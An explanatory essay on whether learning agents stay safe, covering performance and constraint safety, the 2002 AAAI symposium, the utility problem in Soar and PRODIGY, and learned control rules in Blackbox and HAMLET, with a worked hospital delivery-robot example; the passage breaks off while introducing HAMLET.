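# Whether learning agents can remain safe: trade-offs between adaptation, planning speed and solution quality

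## What it means for a learning agent to stay safe

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and uses experience to change how it chooses them. Examples include a warehouse robot that learns which aisles tend to jam and a language model that keeps notes on past tasks and consults them before the next. Learning changes these agents after people have tested them or proved something about them, so those findings may no longer hold.

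Many of the agents that researchers have studied with this in mind are planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner works from a model, which lists the available actions, the conditions each one needs and the changes each one makes. It works out where every possible first action would lead, then where every second action would lead from there, and so on until a sequence reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten actions and about a trillion of twenty.

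A control rule tells a planner which choices to prefer, select or skip during its search. An engineer can write the rule by hand, or the planner can learn it from earlier searches. Skipping saves the most time because it removes whole branches from the search, but the only solution may be on one of them. A preference rule only changes the order of the search, so the planner still reaches every branch if it has enough time.

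Other agents follow a policy instead of searching when they act. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

A planner is sound if every plan it produces works when the agent carries it out, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A complete planner can still be of little use, since it may need a week to find a plan. Planning time is how long the search takes, and coverage is the set or share of problems the agent solves within its time limit. Solution quality is how good a solution is by a stated measure, such as plan length, cost or reward.

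### Two senses of "safe"

After learning, an agent may be worse at its job, or it may do it in a forbidden way. These two failures need separate guarantees.

Performance safety is the guarantee that learning does not reduce coverage, speed or solution quality. S₀ is the set of problems the agent solves before learning, and S₁ is the set it solves afterwards. For a problem p, t₀(p) and t₁(p) are the planning times before and after learning, and c₀(p) and c₁(p) are the corresponding solution costs. The strict form of the guarantee requires that S₀ ⊆ S₁ and that, for every p in S₀, t₁(p) ≤ t₀(p) and c₁(p) ≤ c₀(p). A looser form requires only that the averages over S₀ get no worse. The strict form implies the looser one, but not vice versa.

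Constraint safety is the guarantee that an agent's behaviour stays within stated limits during and after learning. The guarantee has to cover the learning period because an agent that learns by trial and error may break a rule while discovering that doing so has bad consequences. The limits are not relative to a baseline, so a forbidden act is forbidden regardless of how the agent behaved before.

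An agent can be safe without performing well, or the reverse. For example, a hospital delivery robot might learn to cut through the isolation ward. It would deliver everything sooner and by shorter routes, but it would break the one rule the hospital cared about, which was to stay out of that ward. A robot that learned to stay on its charger would break no rules, but it wouldn't deliver anything.

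Learning can produce the first kind of failure without anyone noticing. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal did not explicitly prescribe. A planner can avoid only the side effects its model predicts. If it learned that model from experience and got some detail wrong, its plan can reach the goal and also do damage that no amount of search in the model would have revealed.

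*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a write-up from Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers, describes an agent that had to remove patterns while being penalized for side effects. When the penalty's weight was fairly small, its exact value made little difference. Above roughly 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agent had stopped pursuing reward altogether. In between, the agent did poorly on both performance and side effects. This is one task, and the trade-off need not be so abrupt elsewhere, but the result is evidence against the idea that raising the penalty can always produce a good compromise.

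### A delivery robot learns one rule

An invented numerical example illustrates the difference between a better average and a guarantee. A hospital robot carries supplies from a store room to ten places. Each delivery is a problem for its planner, which has 60 seconds to find a route. After some weeks, the robot's learning component detects that searches along the back corridor seldom find a route, so it adds a control rule that stops the planner from ever searching there.

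| Delivery to | Planning time before (s) | Planning time after (s) | Route before (m) | Route after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | 12 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Pharmacy | 18 | 7 | 55 | 55 |
| Ward A | 9 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Ward B | 25 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Ward C | 14 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| Operating theatre | 30 | 12 | 80 | 80 |
| Kitchen | 22 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| Radiology | 16 | 8 | 50 | 65 |
| Laundry | 20 | 11 | 65 | 68 |
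| Laboratory | 14 | 8 (gives up) | 35 | no route found |

Mean planning time falls from 18 seconds to 8, and planning is faster for every delivery the robot can still plan. But the trip to radiology is now 30% longer, the trip to the laundry is about 5% longer, and the robot can no longer plan a route to the laboratory, whose only door opens onto the back corridor. The planner is still sound, since each route it finds works, but it is no longer complete.

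Somebody who saw only the averages would probably keep the rule, because it halves the planning time and the mean route over the nine deliveries the robot still completes grows only from 55 metres to 57. Averages over solved problems can mislead even more than that. If the laboratory were 125 metres away instead of 35, the mean route would have been 62 metres over ten deliveries before learning and 57 over the remaining nine afterwards. The robot would seem to have found shorter routes, but the mean would have fallen only because the longest delivery was no longer counted.

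The share of problems solved also omits which problems are solved and how much each one matters. If a second rule restored access to the laboratory but blocked the operating theatre, coverage would stay at 90% even though the robot could reach a different set of places. And if the hospital bought the robot mainly to carry blood samples, the laboratory deserves far more weight than one delivery in ten.

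A less strict rule, "search the back corridor last", would have kept the laboratory reachable, though the search would have taken some seconds longer. It might still have lengthened the trip to radiology if the planner stops at the first route it finds.

### The question at Stanford in 2002

*Asimov's Laws* (Gordon-Spears, 2003) notes that commercial and military decision-makers were uneasy about autonomous agents at the time. From 25 to 27 March 2002, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held nine symposia at Stanford University, including one titled "Safe Learning Agents" (Sukhatme, Balch and colleagues, *2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*). Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen, who edited its proceedings, had given a talk called "Toward Safe Learning Agents" at a workshop the year before (Precup, 2001, *Schedule of the Learning Agents Workshop at Agents'2001*).

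Contributors considered an agent safe if users' expectations of what it will do remain reliable after it learns. Most people expect an agent to still solve every problem it could solve before learning, which is the condition S₀ ⊆ S₁. Learning does not guarantee this. In one reported experiment, a successful planner called Blackbox solved far fewer problems once it learned control rules as it went along.

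The ten papers listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* differed on what else the question should include. One contributor complained that most research ignored how long an agent takes to learn and how long its new behaviour takes to run. In a system with deadlines, a correct answer that comes late is a failure. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) considered a user and an artificial agent that have different values and perceive different things. They identified conditions that trust between the two requires and proved constructively that these conditions can always be created.

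Safety also requires more than each agent improving by its own measure. In *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, Jensen and Lesser (2002) imagined ten agents sharing a 100-unit processor. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work, exactly the 8 that each agent needs. When an eleventh agent joins for its own benefit, switching uses 22 units and the system's useful work falls to 78. They called a system "safe" only if local improvement is sure to improve the whole. They acknowledged that the obvious way to ensure this, making the agents independent of one another, also removes the reason for having several.

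*Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, by Miller, Massey and Gardner at Motorola, describes early work on a system that would monitor a driver's attention and choose when and how to give warnings. It would adapt to each driver and car but never take control of the car. They called the system safe if its recommendations made the driver no more likely to make a wrong choice than without it. This definition applies a performance baseline to a matter of life and death, and shows how the two senses of safety can merge in a real product.

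### Monkeys that do not learn

In *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, a paper from a primate laboratory, Bryson and Hauser (2002) argued that failing to learn can protect an agent. They compared an agent's working intelligence to an island of good behaviour in an ocean of useless or dangerous behaviour. Without limits on its learning, an agent can learn behaviour that lies outside the island.

Their evidence came from animals. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but not to flap for food or peck to avoid a shock. Rats that fall ill after drinking bad water learn to recognise its taste or smell, while rats that get a shock for drinking learn to recognise how the water looked or sounded. In each case the animal readily learns connections that are likely to be real and hardly learns others.

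Cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, reach straight for food in a clear box with one open side and hit the plastic again and again. If they first practise with an opaque box, they find the opening and can then manage the clear one. So they can learn the skill, but seeing the food seems to stop them from exploring in the way that would lead them to it.

Bryson and Hauser concluded that, to stay safe, artificial agents will "sometimes fail to exploit potentially useful behaviors", as the monkeys do. Part of their reasoning does not depend on animals. Engineers establish that an agent is reliable through long verification, formal or experimental. To cover behaviour the agent has yet to learn, they would have to verify in advance every new behaviour it might plausibly acquire, which is realistic only if the range is small. In Bryson and Hauser's design method, each module of the agent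 may therefore learn only the kind of thing its memory was built to hold, such as a map or the settings of an arm, while the plan that arbitrates between modules stays fixed. The delivery robot, built this way, could learn how long each corridor takes but never which corridors to ignore. It would still reach the laboratory, but it would forgo most of the ten seconds that the rule saved on an average search.

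The biological half of the argument is a conjecture. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no working model, and a tamarin that keeps hitting clear plastic is not obviously protecting itself from anything. The pigeons and rats are better evidence, but they show only that evolution limits learning, possibly because learning is dangerous, but possibly because it is slow or takes too many resources. Bryson and Hauser's conclusion that constraints on learning are "the only solution" goes further than their evidence, since engineers can test an agent after it has learned.

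### What a guarantee can rest on

A safety guarantee for a learning agent can rest on a proof, a statistical test, or a limit on what the agent may learn.

A proof covers every case that the model contains. Before adopting the rule, the delivery robot could have attempted one with little computation by deleting the back corridor from its map and checking that all ten destinations still had a route. The laboratory would have had none, so the robot would have dropped the rule. Comparing the shortest routes with and without the corridor would have caught the other two losses. One group at the symposium proposed similar checks for agents that take in new behaviour after delivery, requiring each change to an agent's design to pass a written safety policy. Gordon's adaptive agents of 2000 recheck their plans after they learn. All of these checks depend on the model being right, so a proof made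 from last month's map does not cover a door that has since jammed.

People also need to be able to reason about what an agent learns, so some at the symposium wanted agents to learn only in logic, where the result can be inspected. They ruled out reinforcement learning because its behaviour merely emerges. *Safety properties of inductive logic programming* (Nandi Schoots and co-authors, 2021) examines the case for logic. It compares a method that learns logical rules from examples with deep learning on seven properties, including robustness, interpretability and ease of verification. It finds that the logical method has many of these properties in some domains, which is much weaker than a general case for logic.

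A statistical test requires only a sample of problems and some tolerance for error, not a proof, but it can miss rare losses. If one delivery in ten goes to the laboratory, a random sample of ten will include no laboratory deliveries about 35% of the time, and the robot needs 29 trial deliveries for a 95% chance of at least one. If one in a hundred goes there, it needs 299. Miller and colleagues planned to prove what constraints they could, monitor the rest, and run the old and new versions of an agent side by side until they trusted the new one. They listed the amount of experience needed as an open question.

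Limiting what an agent can learn means doing the safety work before it starts. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) gave a reinforcement learner a fixed set of controllers designed so that any way of switching among them is safe. The agent can then learn any rule for when to switch without anyone having to inspect it, which makes the objection that reinforcement learning is too opaque to be safe much weaker. However, the designer must know enough about the system to build the controllers, and the agent loses any useful behaviour outside the set. The size of that loss usually stays unknown because the agent never tries the excluded behaviour.

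## Learned rules that slow the planner down: Soar and PRODIGY

The hospital robot's new rule made its planning faster but left it unable to reach one destination. Learning planners built in the 1980s had a different problem. They could become slower even when every rule they learned was correct. Steven Minton identified this problem in PRODIGY, a planner whose learning component he built for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. The finding that using learned knowledge can take more time than it saves became known as the utility problem. The main cause is match cost, the time a planner spends testing whether its learned rules apply to the current situation.

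### Learning from an explanation

PRODIGY used explanation-based learning. *Explanation-based learning*, an article on the method and its use in PRODIGY, contrasts it with inductive learning, which looks for what many examples have in common. An explanation-based learner uses the model it already has to work out why a single example turned out as it did.

Suppose the hospital robot has one gripper and can put a load down only at its destination. It has to take linen to Ward B, whose only door is shut. The planner tries picking up the linen first, but every continuation fails. The learner uses the model to explain the failure. Opening a door requires an empty gripper, but picking up the linen fills it, and the robot can't empty it before reaching the ward. The learner then generalises by keeping only what the explanation used. The same reasoning holds for any load and any shut door that blocks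 every route, so "linen" and "Ward B's door" become variables. It doesn't depend on the battery level or the time of day, so the learner drops them. Under the resulting control rule, the planner skips picking up a load if a shut door blocks every route to the load's destination.

The explanation is a proof, so the rule is correct wherever the model is. The robot had no proof for its rule about the back corridor, only the observation that searches there seldom succeeded. An explanation-based learner could have skipped the corridor only for destinations that it could prove unreachable that way, and the laboratory was not one of them. But the proof needs a complete and correct model, as Zito-Wolf (1991) pointed out in *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on PRODIGY. The learner also cannot acquire anything that the model does not already imply, so it achieves very little unless it reaches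 the same conclusions sooner.

Most earlier systems of this kind learned only from solutions. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell extended the method to failures and to goal interactions, in which pursuing one goal undoes another. PRODIGY can learn rules for all four kinds of decision it makes as it searches: which point of the search to continue from, which goal to pursue there, which action to use, and which objects to use it on. It learns to prefer choices that worked and to skip choices that failed. If every option but one fails, it learns to select the remaining one. It learns only preferences from goal interactions, because some of them are unavoidable. Most of the useful rules came from failures and goal interactions.

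Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar as an architecture for general intelligence. It learns by a related method called chunking. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When these rules do not determine what to do next, it sets up a subproblem and searches for an answer. Chunking stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk.

To build the chunk, Soar traces the answer back to the facts it came from. Suppose the situation contained facts A to F. During the search, one rule derived G from A and B, another derived H from C and D, a third derived I from E and F, and a fourth derived the answer, J, from H and I. Working backwards from J, Soar reaches C, D, E and F and stores the rule "if C, D, E and F, then J", with variables in place of most particular objects. The rule leaves out A and B because the answer did not depend on them. The next time a similar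 situation arises, Soar gets the answer in one step, without searching.

### What a rule is worth

For learned rules to help, the total benefit of applying them must exceed the total cost of testing whether they apply, as Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, put it. Minton's measure of a single rule's utility is

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × frequency of application) − average match cost

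The frequency is the share of tests in which the rule applies. It matters because the planner spends time matching the rule at every test but saves time only when the rule applies.

Suppose a hypothetical rule takes half a millisecond to test, applies in 2% of tests, and saves 40 milliseconds of search each time it applies. Its utility is 40 × 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.3 milliseconds per test, so it saves 3 seconds over a search with 10,000 tests. If the test took a full millisecond, the utility would be −0.2 milliseconds and the same search would take 2 seconds longer. The rule would still be correct and would still save 40 milliseconds each time it applied, so someone who looked only at those occasions would miss the slowdown.

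PRODIGY estimated each new rule's utility from the example that produced it, then kept measuring while it solved further problems and discarded rules that took more time to test than they saved. It typically kept about 20% of them. *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (Kennedy and De Jong, 2003) reports that in one set of problems, only 19 of the 69 rules PRODIGY had estimated to be useful proved useful in practice. By filtering rules this way and simplifying them so they were faster to test, PRODIGY solved problems in three small domains two to three times faster than before, which was close to the speedup from hand-written rules.

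The filter can still misjudge rules, because a rule's measured saving depends on which other rules are present. Zito-Wolf noted that PRODIGY can credit ineffective rules with some of the savings due to good ones, and so rate both wrongly. Minton also had to order the training problems from easy to hard, because complicated examples produced rules too specific to be very useful. In some later tests, PRODIGY's learner made planning far slower. Its shortcomings led to a more cautious successor, COMPOSER.

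### Fewer steps, but longer ones

Soar had no such filter and kept every chunk. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect on eight small tasks. They separated the number of steps Soar needed from the time each step took, where a step is one action that a rule carries out. Each ratio below is the figure before learning divided by the figure after, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement.

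| Task | Chunks learned | Number of steps | Time per step | Total match time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.59 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 | 0.45 | 5.04 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.20 | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Waterjug | 11 | 9.13 | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 | 0.89 | 10.27 |

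All eight tasks took far fewer steps after learning, but total match time went up in four of them. The worst case was Magic-square, in which Soar has to fill a three-by-three square so that all rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum. It took 6.59 times fewer steps, but each step took about 25 times as long. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.59 × 0.04 ≈ 0.26, which agrees with the reported 0.25 apart from rounding. Soar therefore spent about four times as long matching as it had before learning, with only five chunks added. Total match time for the eight-puzzle was almost unchanged.

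Tambe and colleagues found only these four cases among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, though three more turned up after they had finished. The measured slowdowns understate the problem because the experimenters had shrunk all four tasks, which Soar could not have finished at their original size after learning. The queens puzzle, for example, is normally played on a full chessboard but has only two queens here.

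A slowdown like this can also reduce coverage, even if every rule is correct. Before learning, the hospital robot planned each of its ten deliveries in 9 to 30 seconds, within the 60-second limit. If planning took four times as long, six deliveries would exceed the limit, including the pharmacy and operating theatre deliveries. The robot would then make only four deliveries, although its planner would still be complete in principle.

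### How one rule can cost so much

The Grid task, in which Soar looks for a route between two points on a square grid, shows how learned rules take up time. Suppose Soar has found a route of four links. It learns a chunk that amounts to this rule: if some path of four links leads from the current point to the goal, prefer the first link of that path. The rule is very general because it applies to any two points four links apart, in any direction.

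To test the rule, Soar has to find points that fit its variables. The current point has 4 neighbours, each of those has 4 neighbours, and so on, so the matcher builds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step. Without the chunk, Soar considered 4 options per step, or 16 over the whole route. For a path of six links, the rule would need 5,460 partial matches. In general, a rule with n conditions, each of which can match b facts, needs b + b² + … + bⁿ partial matches.

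Most of the matcher's work is redundant because the 256 paths lead to only 25 different points. Soar's ordinary search could have stopped at the first good path, and control rules could have steered it there. The matcher, however, always finds every possible match and cannot be interrupted. Learning therefore moved the search for a path into the matcher, where no knowledge could guide it.

Some of the slowdown came from testing conditions in a bad order. When Tambe and colleagues computed the best order for each chunk, steps in the four slow tasks became two to three times faster. The steps were still much slower than before learning, and working out the order for one chunk could take up to an hour. No ordering can eliminate the problem, because matching such rules is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time that known methods need grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

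### Putting a limit on the cost of a rule

Tambe and colleagues wanted "safety of chunking", a guarantee that chunking would not degrade Soar's performance. This is performance safety applied to speed. They decided against a filter like PRODIGY's because Soar's design does not let it inspect its own rules. They also rejected a time-out on matching because it might stop a rule that controls an external device just when the device needs it.

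Instead, they restricted the language in which Soar describes a situation, so that an object can have only one value for each attribute. A grid point now has one neighbour above, one below, one to the left and one to the right, rather than being "connected" to four others. The learned rule then describes a particular path, such as up, right, up, right. Each condition can match only one fact, so testing the rule takes 4 partial matches instead of 340, and the work grows in proportion to the number of conditions.

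The new rule is less general than the old one. It covers only one of the 25 points that the old rule could reach, so Soar needs 25 such rules to do the same job. Together they still produce only 100 partial matches, because the repeated paths are gone. In the actual experiment, on a small grid with longer routes, Soar needed 142 chunks instead of 17, but its running time after learning fell from 12.65 seconds to 3.09. For Magic-square, five chunks were enough in both versions, and the time fell from 18.72 seconds to 2.72.

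The Grid comparison is somewhat biased toward the restricted version. The experimenters hand-picked extra training problems until its chunks covered the same situations as the unrestricted version's, and the 3.09 seconds do not include that training. They therefore also ran both versions on 20 random eight-puzzles, with learning on throughout. The restricted version needed more decisions but took less time on every puzzle, which is better evidence that the trade-off is worthwhile.

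Replacing one general rule with many narrow ones doesn't always reduce the work of matching. If the routes form a tree, with exactly one path to each end point, there are no repeated paths to eliminate. Covering every end point then takes as many narrow rules as there are end points, and testing them all takes as much work as testing the one general rule. Tambe and colleagues argued that the work at least grows gradually, as Soar meets each branch, whereas a single general chunk can add all of it at once. Programmers also have to rewrite any unordered set as a list or some other structure. Converting one system of about 450 rules took two working days, but that system used only four such sets and had never produced a chunk that was slow to match.

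Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, instead left the language unchanged. They asked why using a learned rule can take more computation than the search it summarises, and traced the extra computation to information the learner discards. Explanation-based learners usually omit the control rules that steered the original search, because a rule with fewer conditions is more general. Control rules affect only how fast the planner finds an answer, not whether the answer is right, but without them the matcher explores all the paths that the original search avoided. The learner also loses track of partial results that the search had merged because they were equivalent, and it flattens the search's branching structure into a single list of conditions.

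Their modified learner keeps all this information. They proved that using one of its rules never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. In experiments published in 1996, Kim and Rosenbloom had already tested the effect of keeping the structure. On twelve Grid problems, Soar took 0.46 seconds per problem without learning, 1.42 with flattened rules and 0.34 with rules that kept their structure. On Magic-square, it took 4.51 seconds per subproblem without learning and 0.50 with structured rules. With flattened rules, it ran out of memory on the first subproblem, after a single rule had generated more than eight million partial matches.

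The rules become somewhat more specialised, though less so than under the restricted language, and the matcher must handle their structure. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of a proof. Kim and Rosenbloom wanted a proof for systems that act in real time without supervision, because good average speed doesn't help such a system if learning severely slows it at a crucial moment. They noted that, until then, the only other safe option for these systems had been to switch this kind of learning off.

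The proof compares one rule with the one piece of search it replaces. When the planner tests a rule that doesn't apply, the rule replaces no search, so the time spent testing it is wasted. One failed test may take very little time, but a planner that never stops learning may have to run thousands of them at every step.

### Many cheap rules

This build-up can slow a planner down even if each rule is quick to check, so it is a separate problem from that of a single slow rule. The restricted version of Soar already showed signs of it, taking more than twice as long per step after it learned its 142 Grid chunks.

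Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when testing accumulated rules takes as much time as the rules save. Suppose a planner examines C states before learning and C′ afterwards, handling one state takes time R, and testing all the learned rules at one state takes time M. Learning saves (C − C′)R and adds C′M, so it slows the planner down once M exceeds R(C − C′)/C′.

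Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning cuts a search from 1,000 states to 200 and that each state takes 1 millisecond. This saves 800 milliseconds, or 4 milliseconds for each state still searched. If testing a rule takes 0.02 milliseconds, testing 200 rules at each state cancels the saving. More rules can shorten the search only so far, because the planner must still visit the states along the solution, but the time spent testing rules has no upper limit as long as learning continues.

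A planner can avoid much of this slowdown by searching its memory less often. In case-based reasoning, it looks up a similar old solution once at the start and then adapts it. With the same numbers, and if adapting a solution takes as long per state as ordinary search, the look-up could take up to 800 milliseconds before it cancelled out the time saved.

There is some evidence that performance rises and then falls in this way. In 1992 Holder tested a planner that stored useful sequences of actions and could then use each sequence as a single action. After each new sequence, he measured the planner's speed on a separate set of problems. By the end of the runs, speed had fallen to 67% of its peak in one domain and 76% in the other. The exact percentages mean little, since he could have made them as low as he liked by letting the planner keep learning. Holder proposed to stop learning at the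 peak.

In the largest early test, by contrast, the number of partial matches per decision did not rise as the system learned more rules. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) let a system called Dispatcher-Soar learn continuously while it worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation of 61. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 over 200 problems. The researchers had expected matching to require much more computation, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the result.

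The time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks, for reasons that were not identified. After learning, the system needed one-seventh as many decisions on a separate set of ten test problems. If decisions on those problems slowed down to the same degree, the net gain was still about fivefold. The slowdown in this system was therefore small compared with the benefit, but one system with one kind of task cannot show that this is typical.

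Dispatcher-Soar managed this with Soar's ordinary matcher. Doorenbos later developed a faster matching method that lets rules share common tests and avoids work on rules that cannot currently apply. According to Kennedy and De Jong, he took Dispatcher-Soar to 113,938 chunks, learned more than 100,000 in each of six other domains, and made matching about a hundred times faster. Kim and Rosenbloom cite his work as handling more than a million rules, with matching effort growing more slowly than the number of rules. The method does not make the planner less general. But it cannot prevent the slowdown from a single rule whose matching effort grows exponentially, so Kim and Rosenbloom regarded such rules as the unsolved part of the utility problem.

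### Forgetting

A planner can also delete rules that it does not use. Kennedy and De Jong ran several Soar systems for long periods and found that many chunks were never used. In a set of physics problems, Soar used 756 of its 1,373 chunks at least once. In a simulated tank battle, it used 2,591 of 4,437. In some small worlds, Soar also stopped adding chunks without intervention. Four toy blocks allow 5,329 possible problems, but in five runs Soar never learned anything new after the 76th, because its chunks were general enough to cover the rest.

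The tank kept learning for as long as it ran, so the researchers deleted any chunk that had gone unused for 5,000 decisions. They compared ten runs with this forgetting to ten without it. The total time the tank spent choosing its actions was significantly lower with forgetting, at the 99% confidence level. However, if a situation covered by a deleted chunk comes up again, Soar has to repeat the search.

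They deleted only learned chunks, never the rules Soar started with, so Soar could still solve any problem it could solve before learning. When the chunk for a problem has been deleted, Soar goes back to its original search and also has to spend time testing the chunks it kept. This loss is fairly safe compared with the planner before learning, but less safe given what users have come to expect. Because the deleted chunks are those that go unused, rare problems are the most affected. A hospital robot that had learned to plan an emergency delivery quickly might be slow again by the next emergency.

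## Learned rules that lose solutions or worsen plans: Blackbox and HAMLET

The rules that PRODIGY learned from explanations could slow it down, but each came with a proof, so none could make it miss a solution as long as the model was right. Other planners learn rules by induction from examples, which provides no such proof. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2020) gives the example of someone who draws ten red balls from a bag and concludes that all the balls in it are red, though the eleventh may be blue. A planner that induces a wrong control rule in this way may fail on problems it used to solve or find worse plans for them.

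### How a rule removes a solution

Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) explain in *Integrating Planning and Learning* that PRODIGY is sound because it simulates each action of a plan before returning it. It is complete only if it considers every alternative at every decision, so a wrong control rule can make PRODIGY incomplete but not unsound.

A plan results from a chain of decisions, so a rule that removes any one of them removes the whole plan. A problem stays solvable as long as one plan survives. Two rules that are harmless separately can therefore make it unsolvable together. If a robot can reach the laboratory only by a lift or a ramp, it can still get there after learning a rule against one of them, but not after learning rules against both.

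Learned rules are more likely to remove a long solution than a short one. Suppose a problem has only one solution, and the rules remove the right choice at 1% of decisions, independently. A solution that takes 5 decisions survives with probability 0.99⁵, about 95%, but one that takes 50 survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. Rules that work well on small training problems can therefore fail on large ones.

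If the rules remove only the best plan, the planner returns a worse one. Its search doesn't reveal the loss, because it skips the branches that contain the best plan.

### How Blackbox learns its rules

Blackbox turns a planning problem into a large logical formula whose solutions correspond to plans of a given length. It tries short lengths first, so its plans take as few time steps as possible, though several actions can share a step. *Learning Declarative Control Rules for Constraint-Based Planning* (Huang, Selman and Kautz, 2000) added a component that learns control rules. Blackbox uses some of these rules to shrink the formula and adds the others to it as constraints. Either way, Blackbox enforces the rule even when no plan satisfies it.

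The main example is a delivery problem in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between airports. For each kind of action, the component learns select rules, which specify when the planner must perform the action, and reject rules, which specify when it must not.

Blackbox first solves a small problem, and another program deletes any unnecessary actions from the plan. The learner then discards every earlier rule that the plan violates. Next it collects examples, assuming that the plan did everything right. Actions in the plan become examples of what to select, and actions that were possible at some step but not used there become examples of what to reject. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this mislabels some examples, since a different plan might have been just as good. For rules that depend on the current situation, they therefore treat an unused action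 as an example of what to reject only if it conflicted with something in the plan.

The learner turns these examples into rules with a method based on FOIL, a program by J. R. Quinlan that learns logical rules from examples. FOIL starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every example. It adds conditions until the rule covers no counterexamples, stores the rule, sets aside the examples that rule covers and starts again on the rest. To choose between conditions, the Blackbox version scores each candidate rule as (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), where p and n are the numbers of examples and counterexamples the rule covers.

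In one problem, an airplane collects a package in city A and another in city B and takes both to city C. On four occasions it could have unloaded a package in A or B but did not, and in C it unloaded both. A rule that rejects unloading therefore has four examples and two counterexamples. With no conditions, the rule scores 5/8, or about 0.63. FOIL adds the airport's city and the package's destination to the rule, then adds the condition that the destination is not in that city. The rule now covers all four examples and neither counterexample, so its score rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. The learned rule rejects unloading a package from an airplane anywhere outside the package's destination city.

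The rule is right in this domain because any airplane can fly to any airport. But if some airplanes had a short range and packages had to change planes at a hub, the rule would forbid unloading there, and Blackbox could no longer plan any delivery that needed a transfer. FOIL learned the rule from a single plan, which contains no transfer and therefore no evidence against the rule.

### Two protocols, two results

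Huang and colleagues trained Blackbox on two to ten problems in each of five domains. Learning took at most about two minutes and produced between 3 and 17 rules per domain. They then ran Blackbox on 13 larger problems with and without the rules. It was faster with the rules on all 13, by a factor of about 1.6 at the least and 100 or more on several large problems. With the rules, it took between 7 and 260 seconds to solve four problems that it had failed to solve in two hours without them.

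They also reported that the rules maintained or improved plan quality. For one delivery problem, Blackbox with learned rules found a plan with 46 actions, whereas the shortest plan at a 1998 planning competition had 112. A different planner produced the 112-action plan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

Huang and colleagues warned that too small a training set could produce rules that exclude every solution to some problem. This did not happen in their tests, but 13 problems are too few to rule it out. If the rules made one problem in ten unsolvable, a random sample of 13 would still have about a one-in-four chance of including none of those problems. The sample also included four problems that Blackbox could not solve without the rules, so the rules could not make it lose a solution on those.

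*Are Inductive Learning Algorithms Safe in a Continuous Learning Environment?*, a paper AAAI lists for the 2002 symposium, reports a much worse result for the same planner, again with rules learned by FOIL. The paper considers two protocols. Under the sandbox protocol, an agent learns away from its real work and uses what it has learned only afterwards. The incremental protocol is for agents that need to apply a lesson almost as soon as they have learned it. When Blackbox learned incrementally, it solved far fewer problems.

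Both results can be true because the first experiment was much closer to the sandbox. Huang and colleagues trained on a series of solved problems, dropped rules that later plans contradicted, and tested the remaining rules. An agent that applies each lesson at once may use a rule before any later plan could contradict it.

Using a rule early can also prevent the learner from discarding it. The learner discards a rule when it encounters a plan that violates it, but once Blackbox treats the rule as a constraint, every plan Blackbox finds obeys it.

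In the hub example, if Blackbox solves its training problems without the new rule, the first problem with a transfer yields a plan that unloads a package at the hub, and the learner drops the rule. If the rule is already in force, Blackbox finds no plan for that problem, so the learner has nothing to check. The order of the problems also matters, because a transfer problem that came first would have supplied a counterexample, and FOIL would have had to add another condition to the rule. Rules that blocked their own counterexamples may have reduced the number of problems solved in the 2002 experiment, although mislabelled examples or time spent on extra constraints could also have done so.

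An agent that has to learn while it works can limit such losses by keeping its old planner as a fallback. The hospital robot that could no longer plan a route to the laboratory stopped searching after 8 seconds. If it had then searched again without its new rule, it would have found the old route in another 14 seconds, well within its 60-second limit. But the longer the first search runs, the less time is left for the second. The fallback also would not prevent the longer trip to radiology, because the first search succeeds there and the robot would have no reason to search again.

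### Learning from the better plan

HAMLET learns control rules meant to shorten both PRODIGY's searches and its plans. According to *Lazy Incremental Learning of Control Knowledge for Efficiently Obtaining Quality Plans* (Borrajo and Veloso, 1997), HAMLET starts with a rough explanation of why a decision worked. It uses only a few features of the situation and no proof, so the first version of a rule may be too broad or too narrow. HAMLET corrects the rule as it processes more examples.

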